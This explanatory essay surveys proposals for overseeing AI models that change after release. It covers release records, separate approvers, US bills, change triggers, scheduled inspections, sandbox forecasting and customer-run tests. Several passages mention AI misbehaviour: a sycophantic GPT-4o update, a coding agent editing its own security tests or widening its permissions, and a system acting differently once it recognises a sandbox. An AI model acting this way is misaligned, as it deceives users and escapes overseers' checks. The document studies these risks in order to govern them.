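Current policies and laws mostly either trigger a review only at a release or let months of changes take effect before anyone reviews them. Some proposals would keep discrete releases but review them more strictly. Others would start a review on a fixed date or when a test detects a change. Still others would study how a system learns instead of examining every version. Another would have the organisations that depend on a model check it themselves.

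### A recorded decision for every release

Jiang and colleagues call their approach "governed continual release". The developer first sets risk criteria, including results that would require extra safeguards or stop the release. After training a new version, staff assemble an evidence package with the test results, any regressions from earlier versions and their diagnosis of each problem. They also write a change log listing the changes to the data and training goals and the effects they expect. Someone then records an explicit decision to release the version or hold it back. If the version is released, the developer widens access in stages and keeps the previous version ready.

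The paperwork costs little because software can produce much of it during training. Testing is the main expense, and it rises with the number of releases. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers were searching for faults in its servers and had trouble connecting complaints to particular changes. A good change log could have shortened that search.

However, a company can complete the whole procedure and still make a bad decision. An evidence package for the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have contained good test scores and a few testers' vague doubts, which OpenAI already had when it released the model. Jiang and colleagues looked for public evidence of other update techniques in more than 20 language models but did not include this one, so their survey can't show how many developers use it or whether those developers' updates fail less often.

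### Separating the proposer from the approver

Gong and colleagues recommend that whoever proposes a lasting change should not have the authority to approve it. A team that has spent weeks on an update will usually want to release it. They apply the recommendation to AI systems that modify themselves as well as to people. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills but not to edit the security tests or give itself more permissions.

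The proposed change first runs in an isolated copy, or alongside the live system without affecting it. A separate reviewer tests it on material the proposer hasn't seen and decides whether to accept it. If the change would alter the tests or the approval procedure, someone the change can't replace must make the decision. The operator also records anything that later versions build on each accepted change. Otherwise, deleting a bad skill could leave behind workflows an agent had already built from it.

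Gong and colleagues also suggest a way to measure whether an approval process favours risky updates:

shift in risk = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the measured risk of candidate k, qₖ is its share of the proposals and pₖ is its share of what the process selects. Suppose an agent proposes two changes equally often, one leading to harmful actions in 10% of tests and the other in 30%. The average risk of the proposals is 20%. If the process always selects the second change, perhaps because it completes more tasks, the shift is +10 percentage points. To calculate this, the developer has to keep and test the rejected candidates too, which adds to the cost.

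Requiring a separate reviewer to approve changes offers little protection if the proposer and the reviewer have the same blind spots, as two AI models with similar training might. In a company, both may also answer to the same chief executive. An outside reviewer would be more independent but usually slower.

### Bills in the US Congress

Several American bills would give outsiders a larger role. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could demand the model's code, weights and training data. A developer that refused, or deployed a model without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

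The department would test models and report the risks it found, but the bill doesn't amount to a requirement for approval, because it sets no pass mark and gives the department no explicit power to reject a model that does badly. It also doesn't require a new test after each update, so a company that kept cooperating could apparently change its model every night. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, adds that developers wouldn't have to disclose a model before training it or using it internally.

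The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, combines several kinds of review. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that developers would publish a report before or when they deployed a new or substantially modified model. An official would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, so companies could not choose their own definition as they can in California. Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit.

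The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, reports that these developers would have to use a verifier at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding.

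Under this bill, a verifier could notice that a model was becoming a little more dangerous every night, but the government could stop the model only when it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

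Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, outside evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models, and the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's approval to suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from careless or political orders, but it could delay a suspension in an emergency.

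None of these bills would make a developer wait for official approval of each release, so they would slow progress less than a licensing system. They are far from certain to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Triggers based on measured changes

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague terms such as "substantial modification" with three tests, each leading to a different duty.

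| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system fully again, and possibly reconsider its legal classification |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools or computing used per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

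Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative but give no figures. Suppose a regulator chose five points for benchmark scores, two points for refusals and 72 hours for disclosure. A company then gives its chatbot a new system prompt, which it must disclose within 72 hours. In tests, the chatbot now follows a required data format in 93% of answers, down from 99%. If that exceeds the limit for drift, the company must also update its documentation. Refusals of a fixed set of harmful requests fall from 97% to 94%, more than the two-point limit, so the company must repeat its full evaluation even though the model's weights haven't changed.

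The size of a measured change depends on which earlier version the model is compared with. If a model's score on a test of help with biological weapons rises by a tenth of a point every night, after 50 nights it will be five points above the last fully evaluated version but only a tenth of a point above the previous night's. Abraham and Bucknall write about the shift that a change produces, which could mean either comparison, so a regulator would have to specify which one to use.

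They also leave open whether an update must wait for the new evaluation. If it can go ahead, these triggers reveal a problem without preventing it. xAI's outdated instructions were live for only 16 hours, so a company with 72 hours to report such a change could have reported it after the incident was over.

The system would otherwise be fairly economical. Automatic tests could run every night, and the company would pay for a full evaluation only when the results had changed enough. Harmless updates could go out quickly. Companies might still object to the compliance costs, the risk of audits and the loss of freedom to make unannounced changes.

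Companies might also train a model to do well on the fixed tests while its other behaviour drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some secret, but expect that this would only reduce the problem. Outsiders would also need legal protection, because most of the companies Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking in ways that could apply to independent tests. The two researchers propose a safe harbour for non-commercial researchers who explain their methods and notify the company. Open-weight models would still be hard to cover, since anyone who downloads one can change it.

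### Inspections on fixed dates

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions*, Patel suggests that governments that want to evaluate AI companies should inspect them every month or quarter, because a model may soon change every day by learning from millions of sessions. A law that requires checks between training and deployment would then be unworkable, because there would be no gap between the two.

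Patel doesn't describe the inspections in detail. An inspector could test the current version and a few saved snapshots from randomly chosen days, compare them with a fixed earlier version, and read the company's records of changes and incidents. The random choice matters because a company that knew which version the inspector would test could temporarily deploy a more cautious one. Inspections would cost about the same however often the model changed, and the company wouldn't have to delay good updates.

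Harmful updates would also take effect before inspection. Unless someone noticed it sooner, a harmful change would stay in use, on average, for as long as a release gate on the same schedule would delay a good one. If an inspection takes 14 days, the average is about 29 days with monthly inspections and 59 with quarterly ones.

Patel also argues that rules written now would entrench an "archaic and potentially counterproductive approach", because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives a partial answer. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, and would leave detailed technical standards out of the law so that the verifiers could change their methods as AI changed. The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed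 it.

Other details of the bills support Patel's concern. Both rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations, but according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only a power to raise the threshold, not to lower it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a vote of Congress for a new definition. Lawmakers could still legislate and avoid this weakness by making thresholds easier to raise or lower.

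A more serious objection to relying on inspections is that some harm can't be undone, so an inspector who arrives two weeks later can only find out what happened. Gong and colleagues give the example of an AI system that controls an electricity grid and gradually becomes less able to cope with rare emergencies. Once a failure is spreading through the grid, restoring the old software won't stop it. A company also can't recall weights it has published, or instructions for a weapon someone has already received.

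Changes that could cause such harm therefore need a check before they take effect, even if everything else goes out immediately. The check could be automatic. For example, a company could block any nightly version whose score for help with biological weapons was more than five points above its level at the last expert review. If the score rose by a tenth of a point a night, the company would need a new expert review about every seven weeks. The check would work only if the score rose when the real danger did, so the company would need a wide margin below the level it considered unacceptable.

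### Testing how a system learns

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study the different ways a system could develop after deployment. Evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of simulated sessions in a sandbox, a controlled environment. They would write some of the sessions themselves, including attempts to corrupt the system. In others, simulated users would respond to what the system did, or the system would choose its own next task. The copies would learn from each session as they would in public use.

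Evaluators would pause the learning at regular intervals and test each copy's abilities and tendencies. The tests would show how often ordinary use led to bad behaviour, and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.

The recorded histories would also serve as training data for a predictive monitor. Given the system's state at each point in a history and its next few interactions, the monitor would learn to predict the later test results. After deployment, it could warn that a particular copy was likely to become unsafe within, for example, its next 20 sessions. It should also report how uncertain each forecast is and detect patterns that look like an attack. So far, researchers have built something similar only for learning within a single conversation.

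Much of the work comes before deployment. Simulating 200 sessions for each of a thousand copies would take 200,000 sessions, and testing every copy after every 20 sessions would add 10,000 rounds of tests. But the developer could use the results for every user, and would need to repeat the work mainly when it changed the core model or the way the system learned. Testing each copy after each real session would soon take far more work.

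The method may fail if learning is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially. If the initial difference is δ₀ and it grows at rate λ, forecasts stay within a tolerable error a for about

t = (1/λ) × ln(a/δ₀)

Suppose differences in behaviour double every ten sessions, and evaluators can measure behaviour to within 0.1 points and tolerate an error of ten points. Their forecasts will be useful for about 66 sessions. Measuring ten times more precisely would add only about 33 more.

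A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, which Pacchiardi and colleagues compare to the attractors of a dynamical system. If every simulated history leads to the same harmless pattern, evaluators learn nothing about the others. For example, a customer service agent might behave well in every simulation because no simulated customer rewards it for an unreasonable refund. Simulations can therefore prove that a harmful pattern exists, but not that there is none. If 1,000 random histories all turn out well, the true rate of bad ones could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, or 3,000 people among a million users. This estimate also assumes that real users behave like the simulated ones, but attackers won't, and a system that recognises the sandbox may behave differently there.

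Developers could reduce these problems by choosing learning methods that make small differences shrink over time, or by stopping a system from accumulating more experience than the monitor can forecast. A circuit-breaker could pause learning or undo recent changes when forecasts became unreliable. In the example above, that would mean stopping for a new evaluation after 66 sessions at most, so the system would learn less from its work. Companies would have to accept that drawback voluntarily, since Pacchiardi and colleagues leave regulation to later work.

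Pacchiardi and colleagues also respond to several alternative views. They accept that perhaps no general-purpose system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors, but want experiments to settle the question. They argue that existing output filters are not enough, because filters can block clearly harmful text but may miss new abilities or detect them too late. They also reject testing after every learning step, because it suits only narrow systems that learn a series of defined tasks.

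Someone could also object that developers already explore possible behaviour through red-teaming and trial fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that these methods have a similar aim to their plan, but point out that current tests don't use information about what a particular deployed system has experienced. Their plan would improve on these tests if its forecasts worked, but nobody has yet shown that they do for systems that learn over months.

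### Tests run by customers

Even a careful developer can't test for every customer's needs. A change in the format of an answer may not matter to most users but could stop a billing program from working. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that organisations write their own requirements for a model, called production contracts. Each organisation groups its tests by the kind of failure they are meant to catch, and a compatibility gate compares the results with the requirements for each group.

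Their example is an assistant that writes code for business systems. Database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, including some mandatory ones. All output in JSON, a standard data format, must have the correct structure, and no code may fail the security tests. The assistant must pass each of the three groups of tests separately, because an average could hide a serious failure. If it fails any group, the organisation can rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

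Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins was fairly stable across models, but structured output varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another put extra information around its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the model, but a model's answers also vary by chance, and there were too few runs to rule that out.

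Small trials are also a poor basis for strict requirements. If a prompt succeeds five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. In larger trials, a rule that allows no failures can reject models that rarely make mistakes. A model that averages one formatting error per 1,000 answers would fail a 1,000-answer test about 63% of the time. Organisations therefore need to decide how many errors they can tolerate. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their own thresholds by intuition.

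The gate works best when the customer can keep using an old snapshot while testing the new one. If a company changes the model behind an alias without notice, the customer's tests can only catch a problem after the change. Companies also eventually retire old snapshots. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon planned to offer it on its cloud service for another 143 days.

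Customers would pay for these tests, and many would repeat work others had done. In return, a bank could reject an update that suited everyone else, without delaying it for them. But a customer has little reason to look for harm to outsiders, so a firm that uses a model to write invoices won't test whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

### Yearly, daily and personal updates

| Proposal | One model, updated yearly | One model, updated daily | A separate version for each user |
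|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded release with a separate approver | Practical, with time for expert review | Needs automatic approval, with expert review at intervals | Too many versions for people to approve |
| Measured triggers | Mainly useful for changes to prompts, filters and tools between releases | Practical if tests use a fixed reference version | Requires automatic tests of every copy, or of a sample |
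| Fixed inspections | Can catch changes around the model between releases | Catch gradual change, but only after weeks | Can cover only a sample |
| Sandboxes and forecasts | Useful mainly if the system has a lasting memory | Could forecast how the shared model will drift | Designed for this case, but largely untested |
| Customers' own tests | Practical while the old version is available | Practical if tests are automatic and customers can delay updates | Possible for large organisations, but not for most individuals |

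The number of versions causes more difficulty than the speed of change. A company that updates one shared model daily has 365 versions a year to check. If a million users each have a copy that changes daily, the company has a million versions to check every day. Even ten minutes of automatic tests per copy would keep about 7,000 computers running constantly.

Testing a random sample would be much cheaper. If the company tested 300 copies a day, each day's sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one copy with a fault that affected 1% of users. But if only one copy in a million had become dangerous, the chance of including it would be 0.03%. A predictive monitor might help the company choose which copies to test, if its forecasts were reliable.

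Continuously monitoring each personal copy would also reveal a lot about its user. Wilf-Townsend expects this to raise privacy concerns, and suggests that regulators could instead control how developers allow models to change. For example, a rule might let a personal copy learn its user's vocabulary and working habits but prevent it from changing which requests it refuses. Regulators could then review the learning method once instead of reading a million people's histories, provided the developer could show that the restriction held.
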